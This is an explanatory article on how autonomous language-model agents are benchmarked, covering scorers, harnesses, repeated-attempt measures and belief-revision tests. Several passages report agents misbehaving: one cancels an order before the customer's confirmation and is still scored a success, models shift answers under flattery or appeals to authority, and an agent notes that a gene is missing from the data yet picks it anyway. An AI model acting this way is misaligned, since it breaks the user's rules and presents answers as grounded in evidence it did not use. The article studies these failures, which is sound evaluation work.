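# Benchmarks for autonomous language-model agents: belief revision, planning, tool use, adaptation and whole-task execution

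## What an agent benchmark consists of

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing language-model agents. An agent is a language model that receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the functions of a company's database. It repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next. After each attempt, a scorer decides whether the agent succeeded, and the benchmark's score is the share of successes. Developers publish these scores alongside new models, and companies use them to choose between models. Some benchmarks isolate one ability, such as revising a conclusion when new evidence arrives, making a plan, calling software correctly or adjusting to changed conditions. Others require the agent to complete a whole piece of work. How much a score indicates about an agent's capacity to do real work unsupervised depends on what the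 designers included and left out.

Before 2023, most tests of language models required single answers. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, trace these tests from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that leading models have effectively solved. Interactive tests appeared in 2023. AgentBench, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) places among the first, tested models in eight environments. WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, date from the same year. By February 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) had listed 44 agent benchmarks, without claiming that the list was complete.

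### One task from instruction to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop that is small enough to follow step by step. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order. The agent plays the shop assistant, and a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent never sees. The agent starts with the shop's written policy and descriptions of fifteen functions it may call.

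The customer asks for the cancellation. The policy requires an identity check, so the agent asks for an email address and calls a function that looks up the account. It then retrieves the order and confirms that its status is "pending", the only status in which the policy allows cancellation. The agent asks for a reason (the policy accepts two, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake"), lists the details of the cancellation and waits for an explicit yes before calling `cancel_pending_order`, which changes the database. It tells the customer when to expect the refund, and the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the one correct final version and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the task required. If both checks pass, the attempt scores 1; otherwise it scores 0.

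The database, its functions and the simulated customer make up the environment. The program that compares databases is the scorer, or grader. The full record of messages, function calls and results is the trajectory, which some researchers call a transcript or trace. The harness, or scaffold, is the software between the model and the shop that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, which build the text that the model sees at each step, execute the model's actions and record the results, and decide when to stop. In the shop, for example, an attempt ends after at most 30 actions. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes this "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", which runs the whole set of tasks and adds up the results. "Harness" alone usually means the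 agent harness.

### Hidden state and why it calls for beliefs

Researchers often describe such an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decision-making under incomplete information. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, apply it to language-model agents. In plain notation it needs five things:

- a state *s*, everything true of the environment at one moment, including each order's status and what the customer wants;
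- an action *a*, such as a function call or a message;
- a transition *T(s, a)*, the rule that produces the next state;
- an observation *o*, the part of the result that the agent sees;
- a success test *R*, which here gives 1 or 0 at the end.

In the shop, database transitions are deterministic, but the customer's replies vary between attempts. The agent never sees *s* directly, so it must choose its next action using only the history, *h* = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *oₜ*).

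The customer's first message may not reveal the state of the order. One order in the shop's sample data, for a water bottle and an office chair, has the status "processed", so the agent must not cancel it. A customer with that order and a customer with a pending order can open the conversation with identical words, so the agent cannot yet tell the two cases apart, even though they require different final actions. The agent needs a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given the history, *b(s)* = P(*s* | *h*). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods from operations research to the problem of choosing the best action when the agent cannot observe the state directly.

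Suppose 70% of customers who ask for a cancellation have a pending order and the rest have a processed one. The agent's initial belief that a customer's order is pending should then be 0.7. The customer adds that nothing has shipped. If 90% of customers with pending orders would say this, and 60% of those with processed orders, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the order is pending rises only to 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.78. Looking up the order changes the probability to 1 or 0. The lookup doesn't change the database or earn credit by itself, but the agent's decision depends on the result.

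A language model keeps no explicit table of such probabilities. Its next action depends on the text the harness selects for it. Many harnesses summarize or drop old messages when a conversation grows long. If a harness dropped the result of the lookup, the model would have only the customer's word.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

A model acts only through a harness, so Wang and colleagues treat the agent as the model and harness together. They ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model. The harness's effect can look larger in a single comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, under a standardized harness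 and 55.4% under Anthropic's product Claude Code.

Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most comparisons of this type lack a control, because nobody reran the same model and harness to see how much the score varies without any change. They ran seven models under three coding harnesses and included these reruns. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. With Claude Opus 5.5, each harness passed between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks. Some pairings showed larger differences. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another. The gap for Opus 4.5 may therefore well be real but still be a poor guide to how the same two harnesses would compare with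 a different model.

How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models. This reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of code-based research tasks, and 0.15 on the web-browsing test OnlineMind2Web, although the interval around the second figure runs from almost zero to 0.58. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's average reward on the shop tasks by up to 0.267. This result is suggestive at best, because the test used 15 tasks with one attempt each, and the noise in a single attempt at the set was 0.133.

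### Component and end-to-end benchmarks

Designers could turn the cancellation into a component benchmark or an end-to-end benchmark. A component benchmark would give the model the policy, the order record and the customer's confirmation, and check only whether it calls the right function with the right order number and reason. An end-to-end benchmark would start from the customer's first message and score only or mainly whether the whole job got done. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) similarly distinguishes tests of specific capabilities, such as planning or tool use, from tests of several capabilities working together.

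Strong component scores do not guarantee a strong end-to-end score. If a job has five steps and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, independently, it finishes 77% of jobs. Independence is a big assumption, because an agent that notices a failed call can try again, which raises the completion rate, while an early misreading can spoil everything after it, which lowers the rate. Evaluators therefore have to measure the whole task, but a failure is hard to interpret because the score alone doesn't show whether the agent misread the evidence, planned badly or got a function call wrong. Many benchmarks fall between component and whole-task tests. The shop, for example, tests tool use over an entire conversation.

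| Kind of benchmark | What designers vary | What they score | What they tend to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief revision | The evidence, its order and its reliability | Whether the conclusion changes, stays or goes as the evidence requires | The work of finding the evidence |
| Planning | Starting state, goal and constraints | Whether the plan is valid and reaches the goal | Surprises during execution, if the test asks only for a written plan |
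| Tool use | Requests, available functions and rules | The calls and their arguments, or the resulting database | Long projects in which the agent must set its own subgoals |
| Adaptation | Conditions during or between attempts | Performance after the change, or improvement with experience | Practical value, where the environment is a game |
| End-to-end | Whole tasks, often from several fields | The finished product or final state | Which ability failed |

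### Scoring the final state or the trajectory

The shop's scorer does not check the steps the agent took to reach the final database. This makes scoring fast and objective, but the tasks must be written carefully so that each customer's instruction permits exactly one correct final database. The scorer also catches an agent that announces a cancellation without making one. Anthropic gives a similar example in which the message "Your flight has been booked" does not count as success unless the reservation exists in the database.

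This check cannot catch an agent that cancels the order before the customer has said yes. The final database is the same as if the agent had waited, so the attempt scores 1 even though the agent broke the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a score of 1 as possibly necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. *AgentAtlas* (2026) argues more generally that the same final answer may be acceptable or unacceptable depending on which tools the agent used, whether it respected the user's constraints and whether it asked before sensitive actions, all of which are recorded only in the trajectory.

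Anthropic's engineers nonetheless advise against checking for a fixed sequence of function calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not think of. A trajectory scorer can follow this advice and still check the steps that the rules require, such as getting the customer's confirmation, while ignoring the order of the other steps.

Scoring the path also shows partial progress. In the browser tasks of Wang and colleagues, where an agent works across hospital and insurance websites, the model Gemma4-26B under the harness OpenClaw passed 38% of the checks on intermediate steps but completed 4% of the tasks. Either figure alone would be misleading. Benchmarks with this finer scoring are still rare. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* sorted 44 benchmarks by whether they score single turns, milestones or whole attempts, and called the shortage of the finer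 kinds severe.

Some results can't be checked against a single correct database. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores every task against a rubric, using fixed rules where the right answer can be checked and a language model as judge for qualities such as the look of a web page. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model's scores agreed with those of four human experts with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any type of scorer can have faults, which change the score even when the agent stays the same.

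### One attempt or many

An agent that cancels the order correctly once may fail at the same task an hour later. Language models generate text partly at random, and small early differences lead to different courses of action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of its agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and making the models' sampling as deterministic as possible did not remove it. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

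Repeated attempts support three different measures:

- pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds;
- pass@k is the average chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds;
- pass^k ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the average chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

To estimate them, experimenters make *n* attempts at each task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes *c*. Writing C(*n*,*k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the estimates for one task are

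pass^k = C(*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain nothing but successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass^4 comes to 15/70, or 0.21. Simply raising the success rate to the fourth power would give 0.32, and on average that shortcut overstates consistency. Both formulas also assume independent attempts. Files left over from an earlier attempt can break that assumption, so each one should start from a clean environment.

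Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds at every task with probability 0.8, while another always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the other 20%. Both have a pass@1 of 0.8, but the first has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the second has a pass^8 of 0.8. A shop owner could learn which requests the second agent fails at and send those to a person, but the first agent can fail on any order. The first agent does better on pass@8, because it almost always succeeds at least once in eight tries, while the second stays at 0.8. This advantage is useful only if somebody can recognize a successful attempt and discard the rest, as programmers can when they have reliable tests. A shop can't discard a failed attempt that has already wrongly cancelled a customer's order.

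Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% under one harness. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The model therefore nearly always solved or nearly always failed many tasks, but in a typical set of five attempts it both succeeded and failed at least once on about 37% of tasks.

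## Belief revision: when new evidence should change a conclusion

Belief revision means changing, keeping or withdrawing a conclusion as new evidence requires. For example, a shop agent that plans to cancel an order has to give up the plan if it looks up the order and finds it already processed. Dropping a sound conclusion after an irrelevant message is as wrong as ignoring a correction. To score either mistake, test designers need a standard for what the evidence required, and they use two. The logical standard treats a belief as a sentence that the agent either accepts or does not. The Bayesian standard works with probabilities, as in the earlier example of the pending order.

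### The AGM postulates

The logical standard for belief revision is called AGM, after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in a 1985 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates. K stands for everything an agent believes, K ∗ p for its beliefs after it revises them by a new sentence p, and K + p for the result of adding p to K and drawing every consequence without removing anything. In the examples below, an agent that looks after an online shop's computers believes that the database is down and that the shop cannot take orders while it is down.

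- Closure: the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Here it also believes that the shop cannot take orders.
- Success (p is in K ∗ p): the agent believes the new information. If an engineer reports that the database is up, the agent believes that it is up.
- Consistency: the agent's beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself. On hearing that the database is up, the agent stops believing that it is down.
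- Vacuity (if K does not contain not-p, then K ∗ p = K + p): when the new information contradicts nothing, the agent keeps all its old beliefs. A report that last night's backup ran is no reason to stop believing that the database is down.
- Inclusion (K ∗ p is part of K + p): the agent adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. Hearing that the backup ran, it does not conclude that the backup is complete.
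- Extensionality: equivalent sentences have the same effect. "The website and the database are up" changes the agent's beliefs exactly as "the database and the website are up" does.

The AGM postulates often allow more than one revision. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, give the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil and must give up at least one of the three old beliefs, but the postulates don't determine which. AGM theorists make the choice using "entrenchment", an ordering of beliefs by how much the agent would lose in giving them up. A benchmark designer who wants one right answer must either supply such an ordering or build cases that allow only one revision.

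Critics object that the theory describes an idealised reasoner. Closure assumes that the agent sees every consequence of its beliefs, which no person or machine does, and Almeida and Casals add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied that the belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, even if the person has not worked it all out. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the postulates similarly, arguing that they describe rational revision, so a real case that violates them is irrational.

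That defence works less well for Success, which requires the agent to accept whatever it hears. Rejecting a wildly implausible report isn't irrational. A web-browsing agent that obeyed Success would believe each page it read until a later page contradicted it. Logicians have therefore developed versions of belief revision in which the agent accepts only credible information, protects a core of beliefs from change, or accepts only part of a message.

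The postulates are also too weak in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent could satisfy them by forgetting everything else it believes whenever new information contradicts an old belief. The shop's agent could forget the address of the office when it learns that the database is up. Some logicians add a condition of relevance to rule this out. Others add rules for repeated revision. The best known are four by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Under one of these, if later information contradicts earlier information, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have held had it received only the later information.

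### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating handles unreliable evidence more naturally, because it never requires the agent to accept a report outright. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a service is down. It sends a request, which fails. Requests fail with probability 0.9 if the service is down and 0.2 if it is up. Bayes' rule gives

P(down | failure) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

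The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the probability that the service is down divided by the probability that it is up. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each success multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

| Evidence so far | Odds that the service is down | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| One failure | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Two failures | 20.25 | 0.95 |
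| Two failures, then a success | 2.53 | 0.72 |

The success lowers the probability sharply but does not reverse the conclusion. An agent would be overreacting if it announced "the service is up" after one successful request, and ignoring evidence if it kept its estimate at 0.95. The order of the three results does not affect the final figure.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent once the state of the service is known. If a fault in the agent's own network caused both failures, the agent learns almost nothing from the second. The calculation also assumes that the state of the service did not change. If a service that was down had a 30% chance of recovering before the third request, the probability that it was still down after the same success would be 0.20. Logicians make a related distinction between revision, where the agent learns more about an unchanged world, and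 updating, where the world has changed.

A traditional argument for keeping beliefs consistent with probability theory is that others can exploit an agent whose beliefs are not. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use the example of an agent that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Suppose the agent buys a ticket on each outcome at a price equal to its probability, and each ticket pays 1 if its outcome occurs. The agent then spends 1.1 and gets back 1 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

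### Tests that add or change a premise

Most tests of belief revision give a model the evidence directly and treat its stated answer as its belief. They do not measure whether an agent ignores results during its own research or relies on outdated memories.

In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark Belief-R from the suppression task, a psychology experiment from 1989. The model first reads two premises: if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise and answers again. In an "update" case, the third premise is that she will study late if the library stays open. Most people now see the open library as a further requirement, so the right answer becomes that she may or may not study late. In a "maintain" case, the third premise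 is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This only adds another reason to study, so the first conclusion stands.

The final dataset has 1,074 update cases and 670 maintain cases. The benchmark's score, BREU, is the plain average of accuracy on the two kinds. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Models that did well on the two-premise questions did badly when given the third premise, and the best reached a BREU of only about 50%. A model could score 50% by always keeping its first conclusion or by always switching to "may or may not". Models that did better on update cases usually did worse on maintain cases, and asking them to reason step by step barely helped.

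Some errors on the update cases, though, may not be failures of belief revision. Models are asked what *necessarily* follows from the premises, and in classical logic it still follows that the woman studies late, because the premise about the library doesn't contradict the others. An AGM reasoner would also keep that conclusion, by Vacuity. Wilie and colleagues' answer key instead follows how people ordinarily understand such sentences, so a model that takes the premises literally loses points on these cases. Five annotators labelled each question, and the researchers kept the roughly 65% on which at least four agreed.

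*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by editing the premises of existing logic problems so that the effect on the answer is known. An edit may add support for a conclusion, remove its support, add a fact that defeats it or add something irrelevant. Dhanda measures "inertia", the share of cases in which a model that was right at first keeps its old answer when the answer should change, and "over-flip", the share in which it changes a correct answer that should stay the same.

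| Model | Problems | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after | Inertia | Over-flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The smallest model's accuracy after the edit is misleading because the model answered "Uncertain" every time, so it was right only when that was the correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B was right in every case where the edit added support for a conclusion, but it failed to drop the conclusion in every case where the edit removed or defeated its support.

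The samples are so small that Phi-4-mini's drop from 0.95 to 0.85 comes from two problems. Qwen3-4B did not beat Qwen3-1.7B, and Dhanda argues that this counts against the idea that larger models revise better. But the two models were tested on different sets of problems, and both are far smaller than the models companies use for agents. The results show that the failure exists in small models, but provide little evidence about how common it is elsewhere.

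*AGM-Bench* tests the logical postulates with 2,400 synthetic scenarios and seven models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, as Success and Consistency require. They often broke Inclusion, and they often lost beliefs unrelated to the new evidence, which the benchmark counts under "Preservation". Losing unrelated beliefs is a fault in an assistant, although the basic AGM postulates would permit it when the new information contradicts an old belief. Over several successive revisions, the models both kept information that had been retracted and dropped beliefs that the evidence did not affect. Compared with ordinary chat models, the reasoning models were better at a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

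### Following a belief over many turns

A score for the final answer can't show when a belief went wrong. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds*, check the model's beliefs at every turn. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, gives the model a fixed list of hypotheses and asks which ones the evidence still allows. In one environment the model looks for a hidden rule about triples of numbers, and in the other for a fault in an electrical circuit. A program computes the correct set after each turn, so the test needs no human judges.

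Suppose the possible rules are "the numbers ascend", "they add up to more than 10" and "the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5". A short run might go as follows.

| New evidence | Rules still possible |
| --- | --- |
| (4, 5, 6) fits the rule | All three |
| (3, 8, 1) does not fit | Ascending; difference at most 5 |
| (1, 2, 9) fits | Ascending |
| (2, 4, 6) fits | Ascending |
| Correction: (1, 2, 9) does not fit | Difference at most 5 |

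The fourth triple changes nothing, so a model that changes its answer there commits a "Failed Stay". The correction requires the model to drop the ascending rule and restore one it had eliminated, and a wrong answer then is a "Failed Update". Xu and colleagues test for a "Failed Isolation" by adding irrelevant material, such as a claim of authority or an emotional appeal. A model fails if it answers correctly without this material but wrongly with it.

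The researchers ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. Qwen2.5-7B failed 97% to 99% of each kind of test. Qwen3.5-9B did better in the number game, with rates of 47% for Failed Stay, 60% for Failed Update and 84% for Failed Isolation. This scoring produces higher failure rates than a single attempt would. If the three runs were independent and equally likely to fail, a 47% rate would mean that each run failed about 19% of the time.

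Telling models to keep track of the evidence did not reliably help. It halved Qwen2.5-7B's Failed Stay rate on circuits but raised Qwen3.5-9B's Failed Update rate in the number game from 60% to 69%. Training helped much more: when Xu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for matching the correct set of rules, its Failed Stay and Failed Update rates in the number game fell to 0% and 2% on rules it had not trained on. On circuits, which it had never trained on, they fell to 6% and 28%. The untrained model's failures therefore do not reflect a fixed limit for models of its size.

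*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also applies the Bayesian standard turn by turn. In the simplest of its four environments, a model watches 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next flip after each one. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an ideal observer who has seen *h* heads in *t* flips gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1) / (*t* + 2). After 3 heads in 10 flips, that is 0.33. The researchers take the model's own estimate from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers.

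In tests of seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the models generally shifted their predictions in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between different coins. Smaller models often shifted too little, while larger ones often shifted too far, towards near-certainty of heads or tails. Part of this overshooting may come from the question, which asks for a prediction of the next flip. The best guess for a coin that lands tails three times in four is always tails, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "tails" may be giving its best guess rather than its estimate of the odds.

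The harder environments have less of this problem because they separate what a model infers from how it uses the inference. In a film recommender, the model is given 50 ratings from a user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the user's type more accurately but did not reliably predict ratings better. Comparing the models with the ideal observer is a little unfair, since the observer knew each type's full distribution of ratings and the models got only averages. Similarly, in a medical task, models inferred how patients tended to describe their symptoms but still rated moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes.

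### Evidence and social pressure

An agent that changes its answer because a user objected may be responding to evidence or giving in. Under the Bayesian standard, an objection is evidence to the extent that the user is more likely to make it when the agent is wrong than when it is right. If the agent says a server is down and an engineer who has just checked insists that it is up, the agent should take this seriously. If a frustrated customer would say the same whether or not it was true, the agent should not change its estimate, however often the customer repeats the claim.

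Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, make the same distinction for a user's beliefs. They call a change caused by new evidence "revision" and a change caused by the model's nudging "drift". Their 2,400 simulated histories each cover 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. Between conversations, the user's opinion may stay the same, change because of evidence, contradict an earlier statement or come under pressure from the model without new evidence. Human annotators score the user's actual position on several scales from −1 to 1.

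One of the four measures, Belief Revision Accuracy, divides the agent's error about the user's new position by the distance the user moved, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that tracks the change perfectly scores 1, one that still describes the user's old position scores about 0, and one that overshoots badly can score below 0. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Models that adapted strongly to the user drifted easily, while models that stuck more closely to facts missed genuine changes of mind. The benchmark measures how well an agent tracks someone else's opinions, so it provides only indirect evidence of whether the agent would hold its own conclusion under pressure.

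BeliefTrack's isolation tests address that more directly. Xu and colleagues found that appeals to authority caused the most failures, followed by flattery of the model's current answer, then time pressure and emotional appeals. In one of Samanta and colleagues' environments, models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute. They favoured the person telling the story more when talking with that person than when reading the same facts as an observer.

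Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out everything but formal evidence could ignore legitimate feedback. BeliefTrack marks evidence clearly, but a real customer may put a correction, a preference and a complaint in one sentence.

### Right answers with the wrong weight behind them

Two agents can give the same answer now and still respond differently to new evidence, so a test of their initial beliefs alone would not reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the logic of belief revision. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the proposal, Abe still expects Smith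 to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the probabilistic version of this difference. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The researchers call the current prediction the belief's "content". They use "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is worth.

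To measure weight, they give a model some evidence about a coin, add *m* new tosses and ask for its prediction. Repeating this with different proportions of heads shows how strongly the final prediction depends on the old evidence (a slope *a*) and on the new tosses (a slope *S*). The weight is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones counts the old evidence four times as much as the new, so the old evidence has a weight of 16 × 4, or 64.

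Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. A list of 64 coin tosses and a count of the heads and tails in that list are the same evidence, so a model should give each the weight of 64 tosses. Depending on the model, the list received the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the count received the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a model's current estimate was the same for the list and the count, it usually made different predictions after seeing the same 16 new tosses.

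The form of the question also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss followed a list of 64 outcomes fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 is perfect, but barely changed with a source's report of the coin's bias, with a slope of 0.01. A benchmark that uses only one form of a question can therefore miss a belief that another form would reveal. This is another reason to be cautious about the coin results in BayesBench.

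When a harness replaces an agent's long history with a summary, the agent could become much easier or much harder to correct, even if its answer stays the same. An engineer who only compares the answers before and after summarization would miss this change. Coin tosses are a very simple kind of evidence, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown. The engineer can test for it by adding the same new evidence to the full history and to the summary, then comparing the agent's answers.

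### What newer models can do

The discouraging results above come mostly from small or old models. The models in Belief-R date from 2024, and the two reasoning models in AGM-Bench date from early 2025. BayesBench's largest model has 70 billion parameters, and BeliefTrack's full results cover models with 7 and 9 billion. Xu and colleagues tested more capable models only in a pilot, in which GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus played 135 number games with irrelevant material added. Their error rates ranged from 20% to 47%. These errors show that scale did not eliminate the problem, but one small test in one environment can't establish how often these models misjudge evidence in general.

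More recent work suggests that models do much better when they reason at length and run code. Filbry and colleagues tested models on a game of twenty questions and on an invented science where they ran experiments to classify fictional proteins. In the protein task, the designers set the starting probabilities, and a program computes what an ideal reasoner would believe after each result. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten results. With code, they came close to the correct probabilities even when there was no exact formula.

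This seems to conflict with the finding in *AGM-Bench* that reasoning models deteriorate faster over repeated revisions. The models in that benchmark are older, and withdrawing sentences from a set of logically connected beliefs is a different task from recalculating probabilities, so both findings may be right. The protein task also has well-defined probabilities for every result. An agent investigating a real outage has to estimate for itself how often requests fail when the service is up, and if that estimate is bad, it can reach the wrong conclusion even when its arithmetic is correct.

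Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from reasoning in the coin experiments. When a model first wrote down the number of heads and tails, it gave 64 tosses the weight that between 58 and 67 tosses should have, whether it saw them as a list or as a summary. Its answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong.

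## Whether agents act on evidence while they work

To act on evidence while it works, an agent has to find the evidence, notice that it conflicts with a belief, change the belief, and change its next action accordingly. Most tests of belief revision don't require the model to find the evidence itself. A final score combines all four steps, so an agent can fail at one of them and still earn full credit.

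### One run through the four steps

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a file recording gene activity in cells from a human hamstring tendon. The agent had to say which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The answer key listed PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted it from the file.

| Step | What happened in the run |
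| --- | --- |
| Finding the evidence | The agent looked through the file and found no PECAM1 |
| Noticing the conflict | It wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" |
| Changing the belief | It still rated the data as partly supporting its answer |
| Changing the action | It chose PECAM1 as "the only option left" |

The agent earned full credit because the scorer only compared its answer with the key. The answer is also true, but the agent could choose it without any data, since PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells and the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells. A score on a data-analysis benchmark should mean that the agent got its answer from the data, which this agent did not do.

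The four options did not include "cannot tell", but the agent could have reported this in a separate field. Claude Haiku 4.5 used that field to say so in all three of its runs on the same file, then also picked PECAM1. Haiku therefore changed its stated belief about the data but not its answer. A better search tool would not have helped either model, because both had already found the gap.

### Reading the trajectories of scientific agents

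In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues looked for such failures in agents' trajectories across eight scientific domains. In four, the agent carries out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it has to discover something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls in between. In the ion task, the agent adds reagents, heats the sample or performs a flame test, and a simulator computes what it would see. The sample is small, so the agent can't try everything.

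The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total, under two harnesses. They sampled trajectories from the harness in which models write out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. It had to support every label with a quotation, which a program checked against the trajectory. On 25 trajectories, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 92.6%.

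| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers a result and goes on without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

An agent whose first hypothesis was right may have nothing to revise, so the 71% is not a failure rate. Ignoring a result can also be harmless, since many results in a routine procedure probably need no response. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of trajectories in the procedural domains, where they performed best, and in 60% of trajectories in domains where they had to discover something hidden. A stronger sign of a problem is that agents rarely tested and revised hypotheses in the domains that depend on doing so. Even the best combination of model and harness scored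 below 60% on the broadest version of the ion and molecular-structure tasks.

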